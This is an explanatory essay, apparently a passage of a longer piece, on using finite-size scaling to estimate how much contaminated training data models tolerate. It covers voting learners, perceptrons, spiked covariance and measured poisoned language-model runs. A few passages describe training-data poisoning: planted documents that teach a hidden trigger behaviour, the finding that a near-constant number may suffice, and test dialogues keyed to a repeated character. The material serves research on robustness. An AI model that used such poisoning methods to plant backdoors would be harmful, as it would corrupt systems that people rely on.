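# Using finite-size scaling to find how much contaminated training data a model can tolerate, and to forecast the limit for larger models

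## Contaminated training data and the idea of a critical fraction

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it does well on a large set of examples. A language model trains on text. It gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. Developers hold some text back from training and compute the loss on it afterwards. This is called the validation loss, or the clean validation loss if the held-back text is free of the faults in the training set. Some researchers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

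Large models learn from far more text than anyone can check, and some of it is wrong, random, harmful or otherwise unwanted. The contamination fraction, written ε, is the unwanted share of the training data. (Researchers also use "contamination" for the separate problem of test questions leaking into training data.) Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the contaminated source as (1 − ε)P + εQ, where each example comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from the unwanted distribution Q with probability ε. To measure the effect of a given ε, they train two models with the same architecture, amount of data and training schedule, one on clean text and one on the mixture, and compare their perplexity on the same clean text.

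A model might get steadily worse as ε rises, or it might learn well until ε reaches some value and then fail. The critical fraction, ε_c, is the value of ε at which learning would switch from success to failure in an infinitely large system. Real systems are finite, so the switch is gradual. Physicists have the same problem when they simulate materials, and they address it with finite-size scaling. They simulate systems of several small sizes and infer the behaviour of an infinite one from how the transition sharpens and shifts as size grows.

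### Kinds of contamination

Wrong labels are the simplest kind of contamination. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "cat" for a photograph, and the flip rate η is the probability that a wrong label has replaced the right one. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) restates a classical result that, for yes/no labels, D examples with flip rate η are worth about D(1 − 2η)² clean ones. At η = 0.45, (1 − 2η)² is 0.01, so 10,000 examples are worth about 100 clean ones.

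Random text is the easiest kind of contamination for experimenters to make. Subramanyam and colleagues replaced half of the tokens in a chosen share of their samples with random ones. In their most corrupted corpus, half of the samples are corrupted but only about a quarter of the tokens are, so a contamination fraction is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts samples or tokens.

Incorrect answers are fluent but false. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued training existing models on passages about chosen facts. In that paper, ε is the share of passages that assert a plausible falsehood instead of the truth, and it ranged from 0.1 to 1.

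Machine-generated text is growing fastest. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), between 22.9% and 24.4% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) reports significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. The two teams sampled and counted differently. Much machine-written text is accurate and may do no harm, so neither figure can be used directly as a contamination fraction.

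Attackers plant documents in training data to teach a model a hidden behaviour, such as misbehaving when a certain phrase appears. The idea of a critical fraction may not apply to these planted documents, because Halder and colleagues point to evidence that a near-constant number of them is enough, whatever the size of the corpus.

### A learner that takes a majority vote

Suppose that a training set contains n copies of one yes/no fact, and that noise flips each copy with probability η, independently of the others. The learner counts the copies and believes the majority, tossing a coin if there is a tie. On average nη copies are wrong, with a standard deviation of √(nη(1−η)). The learner errs when the wrong copies outnumber n/2, which lies n(½ − η) above the average. Dividing that distance by the standard deviation and using the normal approximation gives

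error ≈ Φ( −√n (1 − 2η) / (2√(η(1−η))) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Squaring the quantity inside Φ gives n(1 − 2η)² divided by 4η(1−η), so the discount for noisy labels reappears here from first principles.

| Flip rate η | Error, n = 100 | Error, n = 400 | Error, n = 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.022 | 0.00003 |
| 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.055 |
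| 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.978 | 0.99997 |

Extra copies help when η is below 0.5, hurt when it is above 0.5, and make no difference when it is exactly 0.5. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the underlying theorem about juries in 1785, and Kalai and Safra use it as their simplest example of a sharp threshold in *Threshold Phenomena and Influences*.

The vote has all the quantities that finite-size scaling needs. The flip rate is the control variable, which an experimenter varies to cross the threshold. The error is the order parameter, whose measured value distinguishes the learning regime from the failing one. The number of copies is the size variable, which grows from one system to the next.

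The error rises more abruptly when there are more copies. With 100 copies, it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as η goes from about 0.436 to 0.564, a width of 0.13. With 400 copies the width is 0.064, and with 1,600 it is 0.032. Quadrupling the number of copies halves the width, so the width is proportional to n^(−1/2). Perkins (2024), in *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures*, calls this range of η the scaling window and derives the same power for a similar case, the chance that at least a third of N coin tosses come up heads. The exponent is conventionally written as −1/ν, so ν = 2 for the majority vote.

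The curves for different n also cross at η = 0.5, so someone who did not know the threshold could find it by plotting the error for two modest values of n and reading off where the curves meet. The threshold would be hard to find from a single curve. At n = 100 the learner already fails 16% of the time at η = 0.45, and nothing in that curve distinguishes η = 0.5 unless one already knows that the error there is one half.

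When the error is plotted against x = (0.5 − η)√n instead of η, the curves for different n nearly coincide close to the threshold. For example, flip rates of 0.45 with 100 copies, 0.475 with 400 and 0.4875 with 1,600 all give x = 0.5, and their errors are 0.157, 0.158 and 0.159. They agree because √(η(1−η)) is almost exactly ½ near the threshold, so the formula reduces to Φ(−2x), which does not depend on n. The agreement gets worse far from the threshold. At x = 2, the full formula gives an error of 0.000006 for 100 copies and 0.00003 for 1,600. When curves from different sizes fall on one curve after the axes are rescaled, this is called data collapse. It is unrelated to "model collapse", the degradation of models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. *A Measure of data-collapse for scaling* (Bhattacharjee and Seno, 2001) traces the technique to Rushbrooke's observation that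 the coexistence curves of many simple systems could fall on a single curve.

### When a steep curve is not a threshold

The threshold can disappear if the learner changes slightly. A learner that uses only the first copy has an error rate of η however many copies there are, so its error rises in a straight line. Kalai and Safra call a voting rule of this type a dictatorship. A learner that takes a majority vote over only the first 100 copies is easier to mistake for one with a threshold. Its error rises quite steeply around η = 0.5, but the rise gets no steeper when the training set grows to a million copies. This is a crossover, a change that looks steep but stays gradual however large the system becomes. Distinguishing it from a true threshold requires comparing training sets of different sizes.

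That is a problem for some published limits. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. They conclude that a model needs at least 50% correct data. But they used only one model and one size of data set, so their results cannot show whether the curve sharpens with size. Outside coding, performance rose most between 10% and 25% correct data, well below the proposed limit. They also describe the effects of 10–25% incorrect data inconsistently, as "insignificant" in the results section and dramatic in the abstract.

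Language models also differ from the voting learner in that training pushes them to reproduce the frequencies in their data. If a model did this perfectly, answers sampled from it would be wrong with probability η, just like those of the learner that reads one copy. Taking its most probable answer instead would make it a majority voter. The same model's error rate can therefore rise in a straight line with η or show a threshold, depending on how its answers are chosen.

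Whether the errors are independent matters at least as much. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with that of every wrong solution his generator could have produced. A model that only matched frequencies would score exactly 50% on this test. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution. When one false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the share was 43.5–48.8% across the four model sizes, and close to 50% after he adjusted for solution length. In this experiment, the models partly filtered out random errors but not consistent ones.

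The flip rate alone does not fix the threshold or the width, and a voting learner shows part of the reason. If wrong copies scatter evenly over k different wrong answers, the right answer stays the most common one until η reaches k/(k+1), which is ½ for a single wrong answer and about 0.92 for twelve. If every error instead spreads by copying, so that 10,000 pages descend from 100 independent sources, the learner effectively has 100 votes.

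Researchers have found a limit like that of the majority vote in at least one kind of language-model training, reinforcement learning with a checker. The model writes answers, a program or another model marks them, and training strengthens whatever earns a good mark. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) define J as the checker's rate of accepting correct answers minus its rate of accepting incorrect ones. Their equations predict that the model learns when J is positive, makes no progress when J is zero, and gives steadily more wrong answers when J is negative. If the checker errs at the same rate η in both directions, then J = 1 − 2η and the switch comes at η = ½. They reproduced the switch with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python programming tasks. Near J = 0, progress in their equations depends on J multiplied by training time, so training time acts as the size variable,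 with ν = 1. The equations also predict that when J is positive, noise mainly slows learning and leaves the final accuracy unchanged. This fits the majority vote, where any flip rate below one half becomes harmless given enough copies.

### The general scaling form

For a system of size N, finite-size scaling assumes that the order parameter m obeys

m(ε, N) = N^(−β/ν) F( (ε − ε_c) N^(1/ν) ).

Here ε is the control variable, and ε_c is the critical value we want to find. The exponent ν sets how fast the transition narrows as size increases. F is the scaling function, the single curve onto which data from every size fall in a successful data collapse. The exponent β describes how the order parameter m vanishes near the threshold in an infinite system, as |ε − ε_c|^β. In a finite system exactly at ε_c, m shrinks as N^(−β/ν).

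The majority vote fits the scaling form with m as the error, ε = η, ε_c = ½, ν = 2, β = 0 and F(x) = Φ(2x). Because β is zero, the raw curves all cross at one height. When β is above zero, they do so only after each curve is multiplied by N^(β/ν). *Critical-point phenomena and finite-size scaling in mean-field equal-coupling photonic networks* (2022), where size is also a count of elements, reports the best collapse at ν = 2.00 ± 0.04, as for the vote, but β = 0.52 ± 0.04.

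*autoScale.py* (Melchert, 2009) works through an example with a known answer, in which the sites of a square grid are filled at random with probability p and the order parameter is the relative size of the largest connected cluster. Collapsing the data from grids of only 128, 256 and 512 sites on a side gave a critical p of 0.59269 ± 0.00007, against an accepted value of 0.592746. The width of the transition shrinks as L^(−3/4), where L is the side length, or equivalently as N^(−3/8), where N = L² is the number of sites, so a value of ν can be interpreted only if the definition of size is given. Physicists still use this scaling form and collapse, for instance in *Measurement-Only Dynamical Phase Transitions in Spin-1 Chains* (2026).

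Seidler and Abel (2025), in *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise*, applied finite-size scaling to neural networks that classify images. They used accuracy as the order parameter, the amount of noise as the control variable and the number of parameters, N, as the system size. As N increased a thousandfold, the range of noise over which accuracy dropped narrowed roughly as N^(−0.27), which corresponds to ν ≈ 3.7. They added the noise to the test images after training, so the result concerns how noisy input affects a trained classifier. It still suggests that a transition in a neural network can sharpen with size in a regular way.

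The scaling form assumes that all the systems belong to one family and differ only in size. This is easy to ensure in a simulated grid but hard in a series of training runs. If the larger runs also use a different optimiser or a different mix of text, F and ε_c may change from one run to the next, and the curves need not cross at the same point.

Finite-size scaling in ε assumes that ε is the only relevant control variable, but Krestnikov's results make the consistency of errors an obvious candidate for a second. If larger corpora contain more copied errors, a plot against ε alone mixes the effects of ε and consistency.

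The sizes must also be large enough, because only then do the curves cross at the critical point. *Percolation through Voids around Overlapping Spheres* (2012) notes this condition, and Melchert advises leaving out the smallest systems. Krestnikov's results show how misleading small models can be. At 3.5 million parameters, the correct solution got 18.6% of the probability against random errors, far below the 50% that frequency matching would give. Part of that shortfall came from the model's limited ability, since a model of the same size trained on a similar corpus with no false solutions still put a third of its probability on wrong strings that were not in its training data. A trend fitted to such models would reflect their limited ability more than their tolerance for error.

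Even a well-behaved series of runs could fail to reveal a fixed limit, because there may be none. Halder et al. and Subramanyam et al. both saw clean performance worsen gradually as contamination rose, with no jump. And if, say, 500 planted documents were enough to corrupt a model of any size, the critical fraction would fall towards zero as the corpus grew, from 0.5% of 100,000 documents to 0.00005% of a billion. Researchers therefore need to find out whether a fixed ε_c exists for large models and, if so, whether they can locate it using small training runs.

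## Why learning can fail abruptly

For some simple learning problems, physicists can calculate the threshold instead of estimating it. They compute the learner's error as the numbers of parameters and examples grow without bound at a fixed ratio. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes sharp transitions between learnable and unlearnable regimes in several models of this kind. Two of the simplest show where the abruptness comes from and how contamination changes it.

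### A student with binary weights

A perceptron is the simplest neural network. It multiplies each of N inputs by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. In a binary perceptron the weights are also +1 or −1, so there are 2^N possible perceptrons. One of them, the "teacher", labels random inputs. Another, the "student", must recover the teacher's weights from these labelled inputs, or examples. α is the number of examples per weight.

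The overlap R measures how close the student is to the teacher. It is 1 if all their weights agree and 0 if only half do. The student's generalisation error is the probability that the two disagree on a new random input, E(R) = arccos(R)/π. This error falls from 0.5 at R = 0 to 0 at R = 1.

A counting argument shows why learning is abrupt. The number of students with overlap R is roughly exp(N S(R)), where

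S(R) = −((1+R)/2) ln((1+R)/2) − ((1−R)/2) ln((1−R)/2)

is the entropy. It falls from ln 2 at R = 0 to zero at R = 1, where only the teacher's own weights remain. A student with overlap R gets all αN examples right with probability (1 − E(R))^(αN), so the expected number of such students is about

exp( N [ S(R) + α ln(1 − E(R)) ] ).

While the bracket is positive for some R, exponentially many wrong students fit the data on average. Once it is negative for every R below 1, the teacher's weights are almost certainly the only ones that fit. This happens at α ≈ 1.448, which Lyuu and Rivin derived in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*. The last wrong students to disappear have R near 0.7 and still get about a quarter of new inputs wrong.

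In this model, a small difference in weights causes a large difference in output, so the survivors do not become gradually more accurate as examples accumulate. A student with 1% of its weights wrong has R = 0.98 but errs on 6.4% of inputs. There are few such students, and the same formula shows that all of them are eliminated by α ≈ 0.85. Mediocre students make more errors but are so much more numerous that some of them survive longer. When the last of these are eliminated, the students closer to the teacher are already gone, so only the teacher remains.

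The value 1.448 is an upper bound, because a few unusual training sets inflate the average count. Györgyi calculated in 1990 that the jump comes near 1.245 for a typical training set, and *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) gives the same figure. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017), Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues proved the formula behind the prediction and put the jump at about 1.249.

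Most training methods tolerate some errors on the training set. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, modelled this with a temperature T. Random training settles on each student with a probability proportional to exp(−training errors/T), so a higher temperature means that errors matter less. When T and α are both large, the typical student has the overlap that minimises

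F(R) = (α/T) E(R) − S(R).

The first term favours accurate students, and the second favours values of R that many students share. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* (Kinzel, 1997) reports that F always has a minimum at R = 1 and has another at a lower R until α/T reaches 2.08. The minimum at lower R is the deeper one until α/T reaches 1.69. The minimum at R = 1 then becomes deeper, so the typical student's error drops from about 30% to zero.

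This jump depends on the weights being discrete. In *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung found that with continuous weights and a smooth training error, the generalisation error eventually falls in proportion to one over the number of examples. Language models have nearly continuous weights, so the binary perceptron does not predict a jump for them. A jump can still occur with continuous weights, however. *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons* (Schottky and Krey, 1997) studies networks with continuous weights and a layer of hidden units between input and output. If the output is the product of the hidden units' signs, the network learns nothing about the rule until α passes a critical value.

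### What wrong labels do to the jump

Suppose that the flip rate η is the same for every input. A student with overlap R then disagrees with a label with probability η + (1 − 2η)E(R). The constant η affects all students equally, so in the high-temperature model the only change is that α/T becomes (1 − 2η)α/T. The jump to zero error survives, but it now requires α/T = 1.69/(1 − 2η). Solving for the flip rate gives a critical value,

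η_c = ½ (1 − 1.69 T/α).

The student tolerates 8% wrong labels at α/T = 2, 25% at 3.38, and 45% at 16.9. As data accumulate, the limit approaches ½, the same as for a majority vote. Schottky and Krey similarly found that most transitions in networks with hidden units persisted under noise, and that a simple rescaling of α often described how they shifted.

Errors that depend on the input can have a very different effect. Sporre's *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks* studies a student that receives only some of the teacher's inputs. For the student, the missing inputs act as Gaussian noise added to the teacher's sum before the teacher takes the sign. If γ² is the share of inputs that the student receives, the first term of F becomes (α/T) arccos(γR)/π, and even a student with perfect weights disagrees with a fraction arccos(γ)/π of the labels.

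With a little of this noise, the student still jumps, but not all the way to perfect weights, and slightly more noise removes the jump. In the high-temperature model, the jump disappears when γ falls below 0.965, which corresponds to about 8% wrong labels. In Sporre's calculation, which doesn't use the high-temperature limit, it disappears below 0.995, or about 3%. With more noise than that, the student still approaches the best possible performance as examples accumulate, but gradually.

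The two kinds of error differ in which examples they mislabel. Noise added to the sum mostly changes labels when the sum is close to zero, where it makes the label almost random. These are the examples that distinguish a nearly correct student from the teacher. Uniform flips leave most of them correctly labelled, so nearly correct students still fit the data noticeably worse than the teacher's weights do.

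The easiest way to contaminate a training set for an experiment on a real model is to flip labels at random, but people and programs make more mistakes on hard cases. An experiment with random flips could therefore find a sharp threshold where natural errors at the same rate would cause a gradual decline in performance.

### Finding a hidden direction

In the second model the contamination fraction ε appears directly. Each of n samples is a list of d numbers. A clean sample has the form

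x = √θ g v + z,

where v is a hidden direction of unit length, g is a standard normal number drawn afresh for each sample, and z consists of d independent standard normal numbers. Clean samples have variance 1 + θ along v and variance 1 in every perpendicular direction, so θ measures the strength of the signal. In a fraction ε of the samples, pure noise z replaces the clean sample. The learner has to find v.

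The usual method is principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the samples vary most. That direction is the leading eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix, and the variance along it is the largest eigenvalue. Mixing in pure noise reduces the true variance along v to 1 + s, where s = (1 − ε)θ.

If d is small and n is huge, any positive s is enough. When d is comparable to n, chance alone produces directions with high variance. For pure noise, the largest eigenvalue approaches (1 + √(d/n))², which is 4 when n = d, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. A strong enough signal produces a separate eigenvalue at

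(1 + s)(1 + (d/n)/s).

This expression is smallest at s = √(d/n), where it equals (1 + √(d/n))², the edge of the noise. For larger s the signal's eigenvalue stands clear of the noise. For smaller s the largest eigenvalue behaves as if there were no signal. The leading eigenvector therefore detects v only if (1 − ε)θ exceeds √(d/n), which gives

ε_c = 1 − √(d/n)/θ.

In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, Baik, Ben Arous and Péché discovered this transition for complex-valued data. Their model had no contamination, but pure-noise samples only lower the effective signal from θ to (1 − ε)θ. In *Limits of spiked random matrices I*, Bloemendal and Virág (2010) proved the corresponding result near the transition for real-valued data. Both papers assume Gaussian samples, and a mixture of clean samples and pure noise is not exactly Gaussian.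 Bloemendal and Virág note, however, that the result extends to other distributions with the same kind of covariance and suitable moments, including this mixture.

The formula gives these critical fractions:

| Signal strength θ | n = d | n = 4d | n = 25d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | fails even on clean data | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

The critical fraction therefore depends on the amount of data per dimension, n/d. With θ = 2, one team could correctly report a limit of 50% and another a limit of 90% for the same algorithm and the same kind of contamination, if the second team had 25 times as much data per dimension. If a series of training runs increases the amount of data relative to the difficulty of the task, a threshold of this kind will rise along the series. Curves from different sizes cross at one point only if n/d stays fixed.

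Unlike the binary perceptron, this model has a continuous transition. A standard formula for large n and d gives the squared overlap between the leading eigenvector and v as

(1 − (d/n)/s²) / (1 + (d/n)/s)

above the threshold and zero below it. With θ = 2 and n = 4d, it is 0.83 on clean data, 0.60 at ε = 0.5, 0.22 at ε = 0.7 and zero from ε = 0.75 onwards. The curve meets zero at an angle, without a jump. Close to the threshold the squared overlap is proportional to ε_c − ε, so the exponent β in the scaling form is 1. This is still a true threshold and not a crossover, because the angle becomes sharper as the system grows.

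Bloemendal and Virág's theorem also gives the width of the transition. Substituting the contaminated signal into their scaling variable turns it into

w = M (ε − ε_c)/(1 − ε_c), with M = (n^(−1/2) + d^(−1/2))^(−2/3).

The critical window is the range of ε in which w is of order one. If n/d is fixed, M grows as n^(1/3), so the window's width shrinks as n^(−1/3) and ν = 3. With θ = 2 and n = 4d, w goes from 0 to 1 over an ε range of about 0.07 when d = 100, 0.033 when d = 1,000 and 0.016 when d = 8,000. Halving the width takes eight times as much data, while the majority vote needs four times as much.

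Contamination with a pattern of its own behaves differently. Suppose that the unwanted samples vary along another direction u, perpendicular to v, with strength θ′. Their variance along u adds εθ′ to the noise, so once there is enough data the leading eigenvector follows v while (1 − ε)θ is greater than εθ′, and u after that. The switch comes at

ε = θ/(θ + θ′),

which is ½ if the two patterns are equally strong. More data does not raise this limit. The transition is also discontinuous. With θ = θ′ = 2 and n = 4d, the squared overlap with v drops from 0.60 to zero at ε = ½. The same algorithm thus has a continuous transition that moves with the amount of data when the contamination is noise, and an abrupt one at a fixed fraction when the contamination is consistent.

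### What the data permit and what training finds

Even after that switch, the second eigenvector points along v, so a learner can fail although the data still contain the information it needs. *Statistical physics of inference* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2015) separates whether the observations contain enough information from whether an efficient algorithm can extract it. It links the difficulty of extracting it to discontinuous transitions, where an algorithm can get stuck in a metastable state. Such a state is better than all nearby states but worse than a distant one, like water that stays liquid below its freezing point.

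Barbier and colleagues found that, in the binary perceptron, the data determine the teacher's weights from 1.249 examples per weight, but approximate message passing finds them only from 1.493. This algorithm repeatedly updates its estimate of each weight and its uncertainty about that estimate. They call the range between these thresholds the hard phase. They knew of no efficient algorithm that does better there, and they conjecture that none exists. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) reports a wider gap for a network with two hidden units and binary weights.

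| Problem | Examples per weight that determine the answer | Examples per weight that message passing needs |
|---|---|---|
| Binary perceptron | 1.249 | 1.493 |
| Two hidden units, binary weights | 1.54 | 1.99 |
| "Symmetric door" rule, binary weights | 1 | 1.566 |

Under the symmetric door rule, the label depends on whether the absolute value of the weighted sum is large or small. Barbier and colleagues also trained an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers on this problem. It learned the rule only approximately and needed considerably more examples and many more iterations than message passing did. As the number of examples falls, a conventionally trained network can therefore fail well before the best known efficient algorithm, which itself fails while the examples still contain enough information to determine the rule.

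A similar gap appears when contamination is the control variable. In the high-temperature perceptron with α/T = 3, the teacher's weights are the most favoured state up to a flip rate of ½(1 − 1.69/3), or 22%. But the poor metastable state exists at any flip rate above ½(1 − 2.08/3), or 15%. Between 15% and 22%, a large student that starts from random weights gets stuck in the poor state, while one that starts close to the teacher's weights stays there. Kinzel calls this dependence on the starting point hysteresis. In an experiment, a model trained from scratch would appear to have a different threshold from one that had first learned from clean data.

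The value of ε at which trained networks fail therefore depends on both the data and the training procedure. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* describes theories in which learning rate, batch size, training time and network width all control the transitions between learning regimes.

*Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data* (Levien and GrandPre, October 2026) solves a new case that has both a noise threshold and a failure of training. The learner receives "bags" of n items, each described by d numbers. Each item's hidden score is its dot product with an unknown vector of strength ρ, and the learner sees only the highest score in each bag. Some bags contain a planted item that points exactly along the unknown vector. Biologists face problems of this form when one antibody sequence among thousands determines how strongly a sample binds.

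The ratio that matters here is a = ln(n)/d. On clean data, the planted item has the highest score in its bag only if a is less than ρ²/2. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ√d disturbs every item's score, the labels identify the planted item only while σ is below

σ_c = ρ √(ρ²/(2a) − 1).

With ρ = 1.2, this limit is 4.4 at a = 0.05, 0.8 at a = 0.5 and zero at a = 0.72. The control variable is noise strength, not the share of bad data, but the threshold depends on the ratio of data to dimension, as it does for the hidden direction. The stage at which noise enters also matters again, since noise added to each bag's final label, after the highest score has been chosen, only adds a constant to the average loss and does not change the average course of training.

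Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, can fail in this model even without noise. It cannot work well with a strict maximum, so the learner uses a softened version that gives every item some weight, with more for higher-scoring items. In the limit of large d, the planted item gets either all of the weight or none of it, depending on the overlap, which measures how closely the learner's current direction matches the true one. If the planted item gets none, the gradient contains no information about the true direction and the overlap never improves. In one of Levien and GrandPre's settings, with ρ = 1.2 and a = 0.05, the initial overlap has to be above 0.29. A random starting direction in 150 dimensions typically has an overlap of about 0.08, so training stalls even though the labels contain enough information to identify the true direction.

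Simulations with d between 22 and 150 showed the predicted split between runs that started above and below the limit. Away from the transitions, the error of the large-d theory shrinks as ln(d)/d, but it grows without bound closer to a transition. Larger simulations soon require much more computation, because the bag size must increase exponentially with d to keep the value of a fixed. At a = 0.05, going from 22 to 270 dimensions increases the bag size from 3 items to about 730,000.

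## How language models respond as contamination rises

Physicists can calculate thresholds for perceptrons and hidden directions because those problems are simple, but nobody can do the same for a language model. Any evidence of a threshold has to come from measured curves of performance against ε. A threshold would appear as a bend that gets sharper in larger systems.

### Matched clean and poisoned runs

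Halder and colleagues made the most direct measurements. They trained language models from scratch on web text, with 135, 388, 490, 774 and 1,287 million parameters. In their experiments ε is the share of tokens that belong to poisoned documents. They report the relative increase in perplexity on clean text,

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model) / (perplexity of the matched clean model) − 1,

so Δ = 0.02 means that the poison raised perplexity by 2%.

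Each poisoned document is a short dialogue in which the user's message contains one unusual character repeated ten times. The reply is random characters in one version and a French translation of an English document in the other. Halder and colleagues measured only how much the poisoning harmed performance on ordinary text, not how reliably the repeated character triggers such a reply.

The damage Δ approximately followed a power law in the contamination ε, Δ ≈ Cε^a, where a is not a whole number. Doubling ε multiplies the damage by 2^a, whether ε goes from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 1% to 2%, so no value of ε is special. These curves show no sign of a threshold, but the law describes small amounts of damage and does not rule out a threshold at higher ε.

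Both C and a drift during training, and at the end of the planned training both are higher in larger models. This could mislead someone looking for a threshold, because two power laws with different exponents always cross. Suppose a small model has Δ = ε and a large one has Δ = 2ε^1.2 (invented numbers). The large model has the smaller Δ below ε = 3.1% and the larger Δ above it. Extra copies likewise help the majority voter below its threshold and hurt it above, but neither of these curves has a threshold. Testing a third or fourth model size would be necessary to show whether the crossing stays in one place.

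The models also differ in how much data they trained on relative to their size. The smallest model trained on 64 tokens per parameter, the 774-million-parameter model on 21, and the largest on 31. The largest model trained on 39.9 billion tokens, about twice what the formula used for the other models would give. Since a critical fraction can depend on the amount of data per dimension, the drift with size may partly reflect these differences in data.

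### Why smooth damage should grow as ε²

Halder and colleagues were surprised by the fractional exponent because a simple argument gives a = 2. Write θ for the model's parameters, L_P(θ) for the loss on clean data and L_Q(θ) for the loss on the unwanted data. Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − ε) L_P(θ) + ε L_Q(θ).

At the clean optimum θ₀, the gradient of the clean loss L_P is zero. The unwanted data add a gradient of εg there, where g is the gradient of their loss, L_Q. This shifts the parameters until the opposing gradient from the curvature of L_P, H, balances it, at a displacement of about −εH⁻¹g. The loss on clean test data is also at its minimum at θ₀, so a small displacement raises it by an amount proportional to the square of the displacement, and therefore to ε².

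For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ, with a clean loss of ½θ² and an unwanted loss of ½(θ − 1)². If a fraction ε of the training data is contaminated, the mixed loss is lowest at θ = ε, where the clean loss is ½ε². Raising ε from 1% to 10% therefore raises the clean loss a hundredfold, from 0.00005 to 0.005.

Halder and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that the losses are analytic near θ₀, meaning that convergent power series describe them there, and that the clean loss curves upwards in every direction. The damage then contains only whole powers of ε and generally starts with ε². A truly fractional exponent is possible only if at least one of these assumptions fails.

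Real training runs stop before they reach the minimum of the clean loss. The loss still has a slope at the stopping point, so a shift in the model's parameters proportional to the contaminated fraction ε can cause damage proportional to ε. If the total number of tokens is fixed, each poisoned token also replaces a clean one, and this loss of clean text has the same effect. In the Chinchilla formula for language-model loss, which Subramanyam and colleagues reproduce, the part that depends on the number of training tokens D is 410.7/D^0.28. Removing 5% of 16.5 billion tokens raises this by about 0.008, which increases perplexity by 0.8% even if the poisoned tokens do no other harm.

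The sum of a term in ε and a term in ε² can easily be mistaken for a fractional power of ε. The sum stays within 8% of a single power law with exponent 1.5 over a tenfold range of ε centred on the point where the two terms are equal. Halder and colleagues consider linear terms of this kind but argue that such terms do not explain the exponents of the stronger models.

### Heavy tails and the two limits

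The proposed explanation is that the data are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Suppose the probability that an example is larger than u falls only as u^(−q), and the learner clips every example at a level τ. Clipping loses some of the clean signal, which causes an error proportional to τ^(−(q−1)), but it also limits the poison's effect to an error proportional to ετ. Raising τ reduces the first error and increases the second. The total error is smallest when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/q), which leaves a displacement proportional to ε^(1−1/q). The damage is proportional to the square of this displacement, so it grows as ε^(2−2/q). The exponent is 4/3 for q = 3 and approaches 2 as the tail gets lighter.

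They argue that limited training time causes the clipping in a language model. Training moves the parameters quickly along directions in which the loss curves strongly and hardly at all along the flattest ones, so longer training corresponds to a higher τ. In a model with 168 million parameters, they found that the share of directions with curvature below λ is roughly proportional to λ^0.33, a heavy tail of nearly flat directions. With the simplest choices for the other quantities in their theory, this exponent gives a ≈ 1.14.

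In this theory, the fractional exponent appears only if training time increases in a particular proportion as ε decreases, but they compared different poison rates at matched training times. At any one training time, their equation for the damage contains only terms in ε and ε², so the measured curves may be passing from an exponent of 1 towards 2. They call the theory a plausible mechanism and note that several of its assumptions lack experimental tests.

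A simpler model has an exact solution, in which the exponent depends on the amount of data. The learner must estimate P unknown numbers from D examples, each carrying information about one of those numbers, chosen at random.

Suppose first that D/P stays fixed as ε approaches zero, so that each unknown has only a few examples. Poison reaches few of the unknowns, but those it reaches have too few clean examples to outweigh it, so their error is of order τ. The average squared error from poison is then proportional to ετ². Clipping adds error of about τ^(−q), the chance that one of the few clean examples exceeds τ. Choosing τ to balance the two errors gives damage proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).

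When D/P becomes very large before ε approaches zero, every unknown has many clean examples and many poisoned ones, so the poison shifts each estimate by about ετ. The squared error is then about (ετ)², and the damage is proportional to ε^(2−2/q), as before. The two limits give different results because the poison causes a few large errors when data are scarce but many small ones when data are ample, and squaring gives more weight to large errors.

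With q = 2, the exponent is 0.5 when data are scarce and 1 when they are ample, so cutting contamination from 1% to 0.01% reduces the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. Simulations for q between 1.5 and 4 matched both formulas. By analogy, Halder and colleagues expect the measured law to hold in language models only while the contaminated fraction ε is larger than roughly the ratio of effective parameters to effective data. An exponent fitted at 1% contamination may therefore be wrong at 0.01%. Neither formula has a threshold below which contamination is harmless, since the damage shrinks to zero only as ε does.

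### Random tokens

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), Ru, Xie and colleagues added sequences of random tokens to OpenWebText, a collection of 8 billion tokens of web text. Their ε is the share of random sequences in the data set. They trained four models, one each with ε at 0%, 1%, 5% and 20%. Each model had 124 million parameters, the same as the smallest GPT-2.

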